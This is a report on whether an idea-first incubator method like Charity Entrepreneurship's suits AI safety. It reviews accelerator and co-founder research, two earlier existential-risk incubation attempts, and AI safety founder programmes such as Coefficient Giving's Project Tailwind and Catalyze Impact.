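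Hallen and colleagues concluded from 70 interviews at eight accelerators that founders benefit mainly from talking to many mentors, customers and other founders in a short time. These conversations can show them better options and stop them from wasting months on bad ones. Experienced founders benefited too.

In *Poised for growth*, Assenova and Amit (2024) studied 8,580 start-ups that had passed the first stage of selection at 408 accelerators around the world, including 4,020 start-ups that got in. The researchers weighted the data to make participants and non-participants similar in their recorded characteristics. A year after the programme, participants had more revenue, full-time employees and venture capital on average. Weighting can't correct for promise that selectors noticed in interviews but didn't record, so selection may still explain some of the difference.

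The benefits also depended on the programme's design. First-time founders and people with less formal education benefited most from a structured curriculum. This is encouraging for CE, which mostly trains people who have never started a charity. Single-industry cohorts did better on revenue, while mixed cohorts did better at raising money. AIM's themed rounds resemble the single-industry cohorts, although a charity's closest equivalent to revenue is usually a grant.

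Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee's *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (2017) comes closest to showing which kind of help matters. Start-Up Chile, a government programme, gave each company about $40,000 and six months of office space without taking a stake. About a fifth of participants also won a place in its "entrepreneurship school" by pitching their business to judges. The programme had a fixed number of places and ranked applicants by score, so the researchers could compare companies just above the cutoff with nearly identical ones just below it. They did the same for the school, which had a less formal cutoff.

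Money and office space alone had no detectable effect on fundraising, size or survival. Among companies that also attended the school, the average amount raised went from $37,000 to $112,000 over the next four to five years, and the average number of employees went from 0.9 to 1.8.

Participants in the school met programme staff, other founders and industry experts for only 30 minutes each month, a few hours in all. They also met prominent visitors, represented the programme at public events and appeared on its website. The researchers acknowledge that some of the benefit could have come from the prestige of being chosen. Only 59 companies in the data attended the school. The estimates apply to applicants near the cutoff, so the best and worst applicants might have responded differently.

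CE could make its own near-miss comparison by following the people it turned down after the final interview to see how many founded a charity anyway. This would help to show whether its best charities would have existed without it. Because each round has so few people, CE would need to combine several years of data.

### Choosing partners, choosing ideas, or both

Boss, Dahlander and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to testing the idea-first method (*Organizing Entrepreneurial Teams*, 2023). It took place on a university course where student teams developed a start-up, and 939 students took part, according to ESMT Berlin's *Entrepreneurs perform better if able to choose ideas OR team members* (2021). Only some students could choose their teammates. Separately, some teams could choose their topic, while the organizers assigned one to the others.

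| | Teammates assigned | Teammates chosen |
|---|---|---|
| **Topic assigned** | Comparison group | Better |
| **Topic chosen** | Better | No better |

Student teams performed better when they could choose either their teammates or their topic, but the benefit disappeared when they could choose both. This may be because people who choose each other tend to think alike, so nobody questions the idea they choose together. Giving the team an idea from outside might prevent this.

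CE falls between two of these groups, because participants choose their partner but usually have only a few ideas to choose from. The experiment gives some support to that arrangement. It also suggests that AIM should be careful about giving founders more freedom over the idea. AIM plans to do this in its animals-only round, although founders there will still have to start from a problem that AIM has researched.

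But this was a course exercise. *Choosing Team Members versus Ideas* (Dahlander and Ihl, 2016), the registered plan for the experiment, lists the outcomes as performance in a business plan exercise and changes in motivation and self-confidence. The students didn't have to work for years with the teammates they chose. The experiment also didn't compare strangers with friends, since students who chose their teammates could have chosen either.

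Entrepreneur First is the large commercial example of matching people before they have an idea. Matt Clifford and Alice Bentinck founded it in London in 2011, and it has since run programmes in several countries. It selects individuals, many with a technical background, and supports them while they look for a co-founder and a business idea. Participants try working in pairs, and if a pair isn't making progress, they split up and try someone else. They usually look for ideas that draw on each person's expertise. Entrepreneur First then chooses which of the resulting companies to fund in return for a stake.

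Entrepreneur First matches founders much as CE does, but it selects founders before ideas. Choosing both a partner and an idea brought no benefit in the student experiment, though people who have left a job to start a company probably choose more carefully than students on a course. Entrepreneur First has produced successful companies, such as Magic Pony Technology, which Twitter bought in 2016. These examples show that strangers can build a valuable company together, but not how often they do or whether they do better than friends.

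### Do founders need a partner?

*Solo vs. Co* (Howell and Bingham, 2019) summarizes the usual case for co-founders: they bring more skills, contacts and money, share the work and support each other emotionally. Most new ventures have more than one founder, and many investors are reluctant to back a company with only one.

Greenberg and Mollick (2020), in *Sole Survivors*, challenged this view with data on companies that had raised money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The data covered 3,526 companies, according to the business news site Afrikan Heroes. Solo founders were about 41% less likely than pairs to dissolve or suspend the business, and 54% less likely than teams of three or more. They also earned more revenue on average than pairs.

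*2 founders are not always better than 1*, an article by Somers about the study, appeared under a summary that called solo founders "twice as likely to succeed". The figures on closures don't show that. If 20% of pairs had closed, for example, a 41% lower risk would mean that about 12% of solo founders had, leaving 88% of solo founders in business compared with 80% of pairs.

The comparison may also make solo founders look better than they are. People who choose to work alone may be more capable, or may have projects simple enough for one person to manage. A solo founder has no partner to fall out with and may keep a small business going long after two people would have given up. All these companies had already raised money from the public, which is one thing a co-founder is supposed to help with.

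Still, companies with one founder can succeed. Kaplan and colleagues could identify the founders of 49 companies, all of which went public, and 21 of these had a single founder. Bonenkamp (2026), in *Solo Founder Startup Statistics*, cites figures from Carta, a company that keeps ownership records for start-ups, according to which the solo share of new American start-ups rose from 23.7% in 2019 to 36.3% in the first half of 2025. Investors have been slower to change. Solo-led companies founded in 2024 received only 14.7% of the cash that companies that young raised by selling shares at a set price.

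This fits the recent experience of AIM's charities, some of which have done well with one founder. CE probably shouldn't push a participant into a doubtful partnership just to avoid launching a charity with one founder.

### Venture studios

Venture studios are the closest commercial equivalent of an idea-first incubator, so good evidence on them would be especially useful. But most published figures on their performance come from the studios themselves or from groups that represent them, and little independent research exists to check those figures against.

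The figures are also easy to misread. If a studio investigates 100 ideas and turns ten into companies, and eight of those raise a first round of investment, it can truthfully report a success rate of 80%. That rate leaves out the 90 ideas the studio abandoned, whereas an independent founder who gives up on a bad idea after six months may be counted as a failed start-up. Some studios also invest in their own companies, so a first round of funding may partly reflect the studio's own opinion.

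A fair comparison would include what the studio spent on the ideas it dropped, and measure its companies by something the studio doesn't control, such as sales or outside investment. It would also allow for the larger stake that studios often take in return for the idea and early work. Without such evidence, CE can't learn much about its own method from the success rates studios report.

### What carries over to charities

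A company finds out fairly quickly if nobody wants to buy what it makes. A charity can keep raising money for an idea that doesn't work, because the people it serves usually pay nothing and its donors rarely see the work. In the Maternal Health Initiative's pilot, for example, more women received advice about contraception, which would have pleased a donor who did not know the idea was flawed.

This makes the choice of idea more important for a charity than for a company. The successful companies that Kaplan and colleagues studied rarely changed their line of business, even though they had customers to tell them when something was wrong. A charity without that information is less likely to notice that it should change, so mistakes in the original research may last longer. But the study's reason for trusting the companies' ideas doesn't apply to charities, because a company that reaches the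 stock market has usually persuaded many customers or investors with money at stake, whereas a charity can survive for years on the confidence of a few donors.

The evidence that programmes help founders applies only partly to charities. Skills such as hiring, budgeting and finding the right experts are useful in any organization. But researchers judged accelerators largely by how much money their companies raised, which is a poor measure for charities. A programme that taught founders to write better proposals would increase donations to good and bad charities alike. Anyone repeating the near-miss comparison for charities would have to measure what they achieved for the people or animals they were meant to help.

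Replacing a founder is also harder in a charity. Venture capitalists can often force a founder out and offer a successor shares. Trustees can dismiss a charity's chief executive, but they have no shares to offer, and a charity with two founders and a small budget may have nobody ready to take over. So for small charities, the finding that investors can improve a company by changing its leader is probably less relevant than the damage that follows the sudden loss of a founder.

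The findings about teams should carry over better, because they are more about how people work together than how they earn money. Greenberg and Mollick analysed for-profit and nonprofit organizations separately, according to NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*, but survival is a poor measure of how much good a nonprofit does.

Charities can make up for some of the missing feedback by paying for trials and fieldwork. This is much harder when an idea's effects take decades to appear, or when researchers disagree about what counts as success, as they often do in AI safety.

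## What happened when the method was first tried on existential risk?

Between 2020 and 2023, two small teams tried to start organizations that would reduce existential risk. Each stopped after about a year or less. Together they used roughly four and a half staff-years and recruited one outside founding team for an idea they had chosen. When one of the teams directly asked people whether they would found an organization based on someone else's idea, about a quarter said yes. Most of the ideas were dropped before anyone was confident they should become organizations.

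### Who wanted to found something?

Jade Leung, Ben Clifford and Rebecca Kagan ran the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project from April 2020 to May 2021. (Longtermists think that protecting people in the far future should be a major priority today.) The project aimed to increase the number of new organizations working on AI risk, biosecurity, recovery from disasters and expanding the effective altruism movement. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, gave it $180,000 in February 2020 and another $500,000 that September. The project used about two staff-years and spent about $300,000, including grants to founders, so it did not end for lack of money.

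In June 2020 the team sent out two surveys for possible founders and received more than 250 responses. Fewer than 25 respondents had a strong record in both entrepreneurship and longtermist work. A strong longtermist record required at least a year or two in a field such as AI safety or biosecurity. Most respondents showed some entrepreneurial inclination but had no strong record in either area.

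The team had promoted the surveys only moderately and thought it had missed many people. But 40 long interviews in early 2021 gave a similar picture, with between one and three dozen people who had both backgrounds. The team considered this too few to build a programme around. The interviews also corrected the surveys' finding about funding. Respondents had often named it as an obstacle, but most interviewees said they weren't short of money. They lacked a structure to work in and good advisers to help them think through ideas.

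One critic thought the team was asking for too much experience, because many founders of successful organizations in the movement, including GiveWell's, had never founded one before. The critic added that if experienced longtermist founders were common, there would be less need for an incubator. Leung agreed that an incubator could work with less experienced people, but said that few were ready to start something substantial immediately. Charity Entrepreneurship's (CE's) record gives some support to both views, since the founders of Fortify Health succeeded as newcomers to their field, while those of CE's foreign aid charity did not.

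In the summer of 2020, Leung also advised three existing start-ups on strategy. They rated the sessions as very useful, but she thought she had mostly brought forward discussions they would have had anyway. There were few such start-ups, and the promising ones could usually find help elsewhere, so the team decided that an incubator should concentrate on starting new organizations.

### Ten fellows without fixed ideas

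In autumn 2020, the project ran a part-time fellowship for ten people. The programme was founder-first, in that fellows arrived without a set idea and spent ten weeks exploring and testing their own. They worked an average of 16 hours a week and received weekly coaching, group meetings and introductions to advisers. One fellow dropped out. Of the other nine, four formed two pairs and five worked alone, making seven groups.

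The groups could seek up to $100,000 from a panel of four grantmakers. Five applied and three received offers:

| Offer | Purpose | What the recipients did |
|---|---|---|
| $53,000 for six months | Research on physical ways to keep people safe and productive | Accepted |
| $30,000 for three months | Explore ways to build the effective altruism movement, including outreach through books | Expected to decline and pursue other work |
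| $16,000 | Support a change of career | Expected to decline; found a job in a related area |

The panel had more than $300,000 available, so the grants were not small for lack of money. It offered the $16,000 partly to steer someone away from the original idea and towards a new career. The $30,000 was more than the pair or individual had requested, but the panel kept the period short because their plan was open-ended. In general, the grantmakers did not fully trust the fellows to make their ideas work alone, and preferred short grants with frequent check-ins. The team later admitted that its enthusiasm for the fellows had kept it from challenging them on the limits of their expertise.

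The fellowship cost about $80,000, mostly for staff time, and took roughly 1,300 hours from staff and advisers. Nine fellows working 16 hours a week for ten weeks would have put in 1,440 hours, so staff and advisers spent almost an hour for every hour a fellow worked. The project produced one funded researcher. A single part-time cohort is too small to show that founder-first programmes fail in this field, and fellows did make progress on their ideas. The team thought a later version should have longer hours, put more effort into matching co-founders, and perhaps give fellows ideas that were already vetted.

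### Fifteen ideas looking for founders

In the spring of 2021, the project tried to match founders to ideas that other people had proposed, which was the closest it came to the method described in this report. The team selected 15 ideas from a longer list it had compiled from public and private sources. It chose ideas that looked ready to start, did not require much specialist knowledge, and had a "patron", a respected member of the effective altruism community who could advise the founder.

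For each idea, the team planned to:

1. Ask the patron what the idea needed to get started.
2. Search for promising founders and ask whether they were interested.
3. Have the patron assess the candidates.

The search for people went better than the team expected. The team found at least some promising candidates for every idea, including those that required specialized experience. It contacted 50 people, and 90% replied. Of the 50, 12 (24%) applied to be the founder and 22% were happy to advise.

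This is the most direct evidence from existential risk work that people will consider founding an organization around someone else's idea. It is stronger evidence than a survey answer because the team was offering a particular idea. But applying is a small commitment compared with running an organization for years. The team also had a list of more than 400 people interested in this kind of work, and if many of the 50 applicants came from that list, the response is weak evidence of how other capable people would react. Since none of the 12 is known to have founded one of these organizations, the pilot couldn't show whether they would have worked well on someone else's idea.

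The ideas were less successful. Four-fifths of the potential patrons were interested in taking part, but 44% decided it was the wrong time to commit, and 22% became less enthusiastic about their ideas as they discussed them in detail. Only one of the 15 ideas reached the stage where a patron assessed candidates.

The team suspended the other 14 for several reasons. Some patrons lost enthusiasm. Some ideas had seemed promising at first, but nobody could judge their value until a team had spent time working out what the organization would do. In a few cases the team concluded that nobody should pursue the idea for several years, or that the next step was a research project. Other ideas needed more ongoing support than the team could offer, because it did not know how long it would exist. Most patrons also preferred a scheme that would support the founder after the match.

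The pilot tested only part of the idea-first method. Most entries on the original list had between one sentence and a few paragraphs of explanation, and few had been carefully vetted. CE researches its final ideas in depth before it offers them to founders. The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project looked for founders without doing most of that research, so it discovered the weaknesses of its ideas while it was already approaching people. Its results suggest that the list of ideas was weak, but that the chances of finding someone to take on a better idea are fairly good.

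### Why the first project closed

The project's own three founders left. In the autumn of 2020, one took an unexpected job that seemed likely to do more good. Another decided to go to graduate school, and the third did not want to continue alone. Their reasons were mostly personal, but one founder also doubted the programme's value, and some or all of them might have stayed if the work had looked more promising.

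They still thought someone should do this work, though they disagreed about how promising it was. They advised against another incubator that tried to cover all of longtermism, and preferred a foundry that specialized in one field, such as AI safety or biosecurity, led by people with experience in it. They also advised against copying Y Combinator, the best-known accelerator for technology companies, because there were fewer than 20 longtermist start-ups to choose from and a bad project could do great harm. The three weren't sure they had the right background themselves.

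### Rethink Priorities starts with 300 ideas

Two years later, a team of generalists took up the work again. Rethink Priorities, a research organization that studies how to do the most good, had created an Existential Security Team in early 2022. That year the team looked for "megaprojects", which could use very large amounts of money and staff. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had become a major donor to work on existential risk, collapsed in November 2022. The team gave up on megaprojects and spent about three months considering what to do instead. Everyone on the team favoured helping new organizations start.

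Ben Snodin's team planned to try three approaches: finding founders for projects it had researched, finding projects to suit unusually talented founders, and hiring one or two "founders in residence" for 3 to 12 months to explore an area and start something in it (Snodin, 2023). It set itself a deadline of 30 June to prepare five detailed plans that it could present to a group of entrepreneurs and executives it had a connection to.

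The team drew up a list of about 300 ideas, four-fifths of them from people outside the team. Three researchers scored the ideas in a weighted factor model, spending about two minutes on each. One or two trusted specialists in each field then commented on the most promising ideas. Next, a researcher spent about half an hour on each of the top 30, and a colleague checked the reasoning. The whole process took around 100 hours, less than a third of the time CE allows to reach a similar point.

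Rethink Priorities published 20 of the surviving ideas, leaving out some of its favourites because they were confidential, sensitive or especially risky. The list included recruiting security experts for AI companies, helping people who build AI systems to move into safety research, and finding customers for equipment that disinfects indoor air with ultraviolet light. The list was provisional, and the team estimated a 40% chance that it would drop any given idea after another 5 to 10 hours of work, roughly the rate at which it had dropped ideas in its previous round.

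A couple of months into the programme, the team decided to work only on AI. Public concern about AI had risen, and the team thought this made it easier to do useful work in the field. The decision ruled out every idea that concerned only other risks, such as biosecurity, including at least five of the 20 on the public list. Some of the ideas the team abandoned in 2023 may therefore have been good.

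From April to the start of December, the team put about 2.5 staff-years into incubation. It seriously considered 19 ideas and searched for founders for four of them. One of those searches led to an outside founding team. The team also ran an AI advocacy project itself, which it had started in June.

Snodin later doubted that the weighted factor model had been the right tool. As far as he remembered, its results did not differ much from the team's first impressions, and the team had scored projects it barely understood. He thought the team would have done better to learn in depth how leading people in AI safety saw the field, even at some risk of adopting their biases. His experience is a fair criticism of scoring an idea in two minutes, but it applies less to CE's version, in which most of the work comes after the quick scores.

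### Recruiting for an AI policy project

The idea that attracted outside founders was a programme to prepare university students for careers in American AI policy. Rethink Priorities argued that people who wanted to do AI safety research already had a fairly clear career path, while those who wanted to work for Congress, a federal agency or a Washington think tank had much less help. The founders would begin with a cheap pilot, such as a campus policy competition within the first three months.

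Rethink Priorities advertised for one full-time founder or two part-time ones, with applications due by 25 September 2023. It offered $4,500 to $6,500 a month, initial funding, research support and help with administration. The founders would have "full responsibility" for the project's success, but an advisory committee would provisionally govern the project and comment on strategy. They would therefore have less control than CE's founders, though they could later make the project independent and set their own salaries.

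The open advertisement was slightly at odds with the team's earlier view that only a few well-placed people should try this idea. A clumsy programme could spread harmful ideas or damage the reputation of AI safety, so the team had to rely on its selection process to find the right people. Snodin says few candidates had the skills the team most wanted, such as good knowledge of careers in American policy.

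The team chose Coby Joseph and Aishwarya Saxena. Joseph had founded a university nonprofit that raised $300,000 for charity over three years. Saxena had a doctorate in law, had worked on climate and nuclear law, and had headed legal work and partnerships at a software start-up. They had not worked together before. CE's participants spend weeks on joint projects before they choose a partner, but Rethink Priorities paired these two through a hiring process.

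Manifund's *Field building in universities for AI policy careers in the US* describes how the project would be funded. Manifund is a website where donors fund projects and publicly explain their reasons. A $25,000 grant would pay for a venue and other costs of the pilot, and Rethink Priorities guaranteed up to $50,000 to support the founders for up to four months while it looked for other donors. According to the plan, the project could fail if it raised too little money, if the pilot did no good or did harm, or if the founders performed poorly or could not work together.

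Renan Araujo made the $25,000 grant. He had been on the incubation team and would help oversee the project, and he disclosed both facts. His closeness to the project meant he could guide it better than most donors could, but it also means the grant was not an outsider's endorsement of the idea.

### Why Rethink Priorities stopped

The team had hoped to launch one new project by the end of October 2023. The founders were due to start in early January, so the launch would be only a couple of months late. Snodin thought the pace counted slightly to moderately against the team's ability to do this work. He estimated that five similar people working full time could launch about two projects a year, or one for every 2.5 staff-years. CE's first two charities each took about one staff-year of research, but that figure doesn't include finding and supporting founders, so the real difference is smaller.

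Even so, the team decided to stop looking for outside founders by default and to consider other ways of helping, such as running projects itself. Snodin gave three main reasons.

Snodin found money harder to raise than expected, even after allowing for the collapse of FTX. Funders set a higher bar, took longer to decide and were more sceptical of incubation than he had realized. This made new projects less valuable, because they would compete with existing ones for limited funding. It also meant the team could not offer founders much financial security. He expected funding for AI risk projects to improve within one to two years.

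Projects in AI risk were also harder for his team to incubate than projects in areas it knew better. Most were not products, and founders could not quickly tell whether they were working, so ordinary business experience was less useful. Founders needed to know the field and the people in it, and to care strongly about extreme risks, because a poor project could do harm. The team had hoped to recruit entrepreneurs who were new to effective altruism, but found that these projects suited them badly. In 2021, Leung and her colleagues had also found almost no longtermist ideas for people with a conventional start-up background.

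The third reason was that the supply of founders seemed weaker than expected. The evidence for this is thin, because the team completed a full, formal search for only one of its four ideas, and the offer was a few months' stipend for a project with uncertain funding. An experienced policy professional could have liked the idea but declined to leave a permanent job for it. Snodin had especially low confidence in this conclusion. Several promising founders who were already well connected in the field had asked the team for help unprompted, but the team couldn't offer much.

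Snodin considered the difficulty of finding good ideas a less important reason, but the team spent many hours on projects that it eventually judged not good enough. An area could look neglected after a fairly thorough investigation and still turn out to be crowded. Some ideas, such as a new research agenda, needed an existing organization more than a founder.

### What funders doubted

Funders also told Snodin what they thought of incubation itself, though they did not claim to have thought about it very deeply. Some were unsure whether the field needed more projects at all, or would gain more from improving existing ones. Others suspected that giving founders an idea works less well than letting them find their own.

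Their doubt about supplying ideas challenges a central part of the method, but they seem to have offered no evidence for it. Fortify Health is a clear counterexample from another field, and the 12 people who applied in the matchmaking pilot show at least that some founders are open to being given an idea. Neither case shows that a founder of an AI safety organization can succeed with someone else's plan, particularly one that will need to change often.

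Funders also had doubts about the team. Its members had one to five years of experience in existential risk work, and funders did not find their incubation record compelling. If finding exceptional founders was the hard part, funders saw no clear reason to expect the team to be unusually good at it. Snodin largely accepted this. He advised people who wanted to start an incubator to get more experience founding organizations first, which would help them advise founders, attract them and raise money.

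The team did have some relevant experience. Rethink Priorities' *Existential Security Incubation* credits it with Condor Camp, a programme to find talented people in Brazil who could work on existential risk. Araujo developed the idea as a research project and ran a pilot. After a year of experiments, Carmen Medina took over as director of a working programme. Such a programme is easier to judge than a written proposal, but someone on the incubator's staff first has to spend a year building it.

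The founder-in-residence scheme met with similar scepticism. In 2023 Rethink Priorities asked donors on Manifund to pay for one founder for 12 months. Austin Chen of Manifund liked the team's general approach but did not know of any outstanding technology company that had begun this way. He added that Y Combinator's experiment with accepting founders without an idea seemed to have gone badly. Snodin answered that existential risk was different enough from business to make a trial worthwhile, but the team never ran the trial. Chen's examples concern founders who had to find their own ideas, and he noted that CE seemed to do well by giving people ideas to work on.

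### What happened to the projects

The fellow who accepted the $53,000 in 2021 was Josh Jacobson. He planned to study measures such as cleaner indoor air and preparations for earthquakes or nuclear war, then help people working on longtermist causes adopt the best ones. He could receive another $53,000 after six months of full-time work. In an undated forum profile, Jacobson says he spends time on "derisking research", which sounds like the same project. It is unclear whether he received the second payment, and nothing indicates that an organization grew out of the research.

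The university project is also hard to follow after its launch. More than a year after the grant, Manifund still listed it as active and showed no report on the pilot. Founders Pledge's *Dr Aishwarya Saxena* describes a climate researcher with a matching background in nuclear law who joined Founders Pledge in August 2023 and apparently still worked there in 2025. If this is the same person, she had another job throughout the project. She may still have stayed with the project, since Rethink Priorities had been willing to accept part-time founders.

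Rethink Priorities' *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support in 2025* names six projects that the organization supported in 2024, but doesn't list this project by its original description. The list is incomplete, and the project may have changed its name. It is unclear whether one of the six, the Vista Institute for AI Policy, is connected to it. The founders were due to start in January 2024, so the project can't count as a durable organization before January 2027.

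Outsiders can learn even less about the AI advocacy project. Rethink Priorities' team devoted about 0.4 staff-years to it in 2023, in addition to the 2.5 for incubation. Snodin believed the project had a positive effect, but he did not name it or describe what it did.

The team's members soon moved on to other work. Araujo and a colleague joined the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and Rethink Priorities announced that former members of the team and of its AI governance department were working under a new name. Good Ventures' *Rethink Priorities* (2024) records a grant of $2.1 million that January for six programmes, one of which was still existential security, but this doesn't show that incubation continued.

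The cost of the 2023 attempt is uncertain too. Rethink Priorities expected to spend about $11.4 million that year and devoted 10% of its resources to existential security. That would be around $1.1 million, but it covers the whole year and includes work other than incubation. The only separate figure is the roughly $65,000 that the team set aside to start the university project.

### Where the ideas were lost

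The matchmaking pilot and Rethink Priorities' programme both began with more ideas than they could possibly launch, but they eliminated them at different points:

| Stage | Matchmaking pilot, 2021 | Rethink Priorities, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas on the first list | Not reported | About 300 |
| Ideas considered seriously | 15 | 19 |
| Ideas taken to a search for founders | Up to 15 | 4 |
| Ideas for which candidates had a full assessment | 1 | 1 |
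| Outside founding teams | None known | 1 |

Rethink Priorities first cut its list from about 300 ideas to 19. Dropping ideas at this stage wasted the least work, because the team had spent only minutes on most of them and had not yet asked anyone to found them. It then dropped 15 of the 19 before searching for founders. The matchmaking pilot lost 14 of its 15 ideas between finding possible founders and having a patron assess them. By then, patrons and candidates had spent time on the ideas, as had the people running the pilot.

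The two programmes look more alike if we leave out Rethink Priorities' first list and count only the ideas each considered seriously. Only one of 15 ideas in one programme and one of 19 in the other reached a full assessment of candidates. In both, people who looked closely at an idea often found that it was less ready, less neglected or less suitable for a new organization than it had seemed.

CE also rejects nearly all its ideas, but those it recommends are much more likely to become charities. More than half of its recommendations from the year to March 2025 soon did, compared with one of the four ideas for which Rethink Priorities sought founders. CE had more evidence to work with. It also let a whole cohort choose among several ideas and partners, a combination that neither existential risk team tried. When his team stopped, Snodin listed a CE-style cohort among the approaches that still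 seemed promising for AI risk.

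## Which AI safety programmes supply the idea, and which only the co-founder?

Most AI safety founder programmes that ran between 2024 and 2026 left the idea to the founder and offered a co-founder, advice, office space or money. The main exception is the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, which lists projects it wants and looks for people to start them. Catalyze Impact came closest to copying Charity Entrepreneurship (CE), but it adopted only CE's use of cohorts and co-founder matching, not its research into ideas. Almost all the reported results come from the programmes themselves, and the best-documented cohort finished only in February 2025.

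### Coefficient Giving goes looking for founders

Luke Muehlhauser leads Coefficient Giving's team for AI governance and policy. Posting as lukeprog (2025), in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, he wrote that most activities that would make advanced AI go better had no significant project behind them, mainly because funders received few promising applications. He listed examples:

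- policy work in important countries that others neglect
- better model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave
- software that would help AI companies detect and block the theft of their models
- tools to spot dangerous AI behaviour in everyday use
- technology to verify international AI treaties

Some of these already had people working on them, though not on the scale he wanted.

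Coefficient Giving's remedy is what it calls active grantmaking, in which its staff scope a project that would fill a gap, headhunt a suitable founder, and persuade that person to take the money and build it. The project then changes to fit the founder's strengths and views. Headhunting can reach someone who would never have applied to an open call like CE's.

Muehlhauser thinks the method has been a great success the several times Coefficient Giving has used it. He doesn't name the organizations, so outsiders can't check his assessment.

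He also says it takes far more staff time than assessing applications. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, but only a tiny number of advisers able to vet projects or headhunt founders for new ones. A recruitment post has an obvious reason to stress the shortage. Still, Rethink Priorities' team gave up in 2023 partly because money was so hard to raise, whereas Coefficient Giving now has more money than its staff can place.

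### Project Tailwind

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving opened its search to the public. Its *About Project Tailwind* describes a call for founders of ambitious AI safety initiatives, supported by talent scouts, a bounty for successful referrals, and pitch days and workshops run with other organizations. The grantmaker especially hopes to attract people who now work at the leading AI companies.

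Every idea listed in Coefficient Giving's *Build something important* has the backing of one of its grantmakers, who has studied the problem and hopes to pay for work on it. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Coefficient Giving also invites people with a better idea to pitch it, and says it expects the best founders to have strong opinions of their own. Existing teams can apply too. Tailwind is therefore a published request with an open grant round, while active grantmaking is closer to the idea-first method.

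The grants are very large for new organizations:

| Stage | Grant | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed, to test an idea and build a team | $200,000–$2 million | 9–18 months |
| Seed, to launch and grow | $2–20 million | 18–36 months |
| Scale | $20 million to over $200 million | Not fixed |

Even the smallest grant is more than the $174,000 that CE's autumn 2025 charities raised on average. Founders can apply for the next stage as soon as they have something to show, even three months into a pre-seed grant. Coefficient Giving also wants founders to pay competitive salaries. This removes one of the obstacles that Snodin described in 2023, when his team could offer founders little financial security.

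Tailwind has a lighter selection process than CE, which uses five stages. Promising candidates submit a proposal, and the strongest go to a short pitch meeting, after which Coefficient Giving aims to decide quickly. The call doesn't include a cohort, a training course or structured co-founder matching. In effect, Coefficient Giving gives founders a rough idea and a lot of money, and expects them to work out the rest themselves. This was Coefficient Giving's first call of this kind, and there are no results yet.

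Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the funder's commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field at $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and probably more than $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving gave $160 million to Resolution, a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving that will do alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It also approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved this funding 12 days after the first conversation. It is unclear whether the funder or the founder came up with the idea for either organization, so they show how much money is available for new organizations but provide little evidence about the idea-first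 method.

### A spin-off in search of a second founder

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, used the idea-first method on a smaller scale in one search. CEA was helping student AI safety groups and had tested a scheme that paired their organizers with experienced mentors for two semesters. It decided that this work should move to a separate organization.

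CEA first hired Agustín Covarrubias as a co-founder, and he helped plan the spin-off for a couple of months. CEA then advertised for a second co-founder. It would pay for that person's work until late July, but the longer commitment depended on the new organization finding funding.

The second founder would inherit an idea, a partner and a tested programme, a much safer start than most founders get. Rethink Priorities had built Condor Camp in a similar way. But the approach suits work that an established charity can try out first, such as mentoring students. A charity would find it much harder to test a treaty verification system alongside its other work.

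### Wish lists from investors and foundations

Some other backers of new organizations also publish what they would like to see, but leave more of the choice to the founder.

Halcyon Futures, which Mike McCormick founded in 2023, combines a charity with a venture capital firm. It picks accomplished leaders, challenges them to work on the dangers of advanced AI, and offers grants, career advice and help with starting an organization. Halcyon chooses the leader before the project, though it has preferences about the subject. When it offered to supervise trainees at MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, it asked for projects on a list of topics that included protecting critical infrastructure and securing AI models against theft (MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)*).

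In his profile in Founder Lodge's directory entry *Halcyon Futures*, McCormick says that in two years Halcyon helped founders launch more than 20 organizations and companies, and helped them raise over $300 million afterwards. If this is right, Halcyon is among the most productive programmes in the field. But "helped" could mean anything from proposing the idea to making a small investment in a company that was already under way. Granted AI, a site that lists funding opportunities, counts at least 13 companies in the portfolio of Halcyon's venture fund, including Goodfire, Transluce and Andon Labs. The $300 million averages about $15 million per organization, which is less impressive if one or two companies raised most of it.

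The Future of Life Foundation aims to steer powerful technologies away from extreme risks, partly by "developing and supporting institutions". That mission could equally fit an organization that recruits founders for its own ideas or one that backs other people's plans.

Fifty Years, an American investment firm, runs a 13-week programme called 5050 for scientists and engineers who are considering founding a company. Fifty Years' *Build an Aligned AI Future* lists five AI safety start-ups that the firm would like to back, including one that would provide "mission control" for AI agents and another that would build tools to supervise many agents working together. The programme also accepts people with other ideas or no settled idea, and partly aims to help them work out whether they should found a company at all. Fifty Years says 5050 has helped launch 78 companies, but that figure covers the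 whole programme, which began with other fields, so it doesn't show how many came from the newer AI safety track.

### What Catalyze Impact took from CE

Catalyze Impact originally announced its programme as similar to CE's. Alexandra Bos, who started it, had reached about the top 3% of more than 1,000 applicants in a CE selection round. But while CE thinks certain charities are missing, Catalyze thought AI safety had too few employers, so trained researchers ended up working alone or left the field. If the problem is a lack of employers, it matters less which organization someone founds, as long as it is good enough to raise money and hire people.

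In a funding application on Manifund, Catalyze Impact planned to recruit up to 20 researchers and generalists. Each researcher would propose a direction for an organization, and a panel of experts with varied views would judge the proposals. Generalists would have at least about two years of project management experience and, ideally, a record of starting things. The programme would then bring the researchers and generalists together.

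Although the programme was founder-first, about half the participants would probably take up another person's idea. A generalist at Catalyze would be in much the same position as a founder at CE, except that the idea would come from a partner with a personal stake in it instead of from a research team. That stake could strengthen commitment, but it could also make it awkward to say that the idea is bad.

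Participants would spend the first month online, attending workshops and testing possible partners through joint assignments. They would then spend two months in London, building their organizations and meeting advisers and donors.

The full version of Catalyze Impact's AI safety incubation programme would have cost $635,000, mostly for housing, stipends and staff. Catalyze said it would try to run a reduced version if it raised at least $260,000. Some months later it had raised only about $130,000, but it decided to go ahead with an adjusted programme. The start moved from the first quarter of 2024 to November. Catalyze had planned to pay every participant a stipend of $2,400 a month, but participants could instead request a stipend, according to its *AI safety incubation program applications open*.

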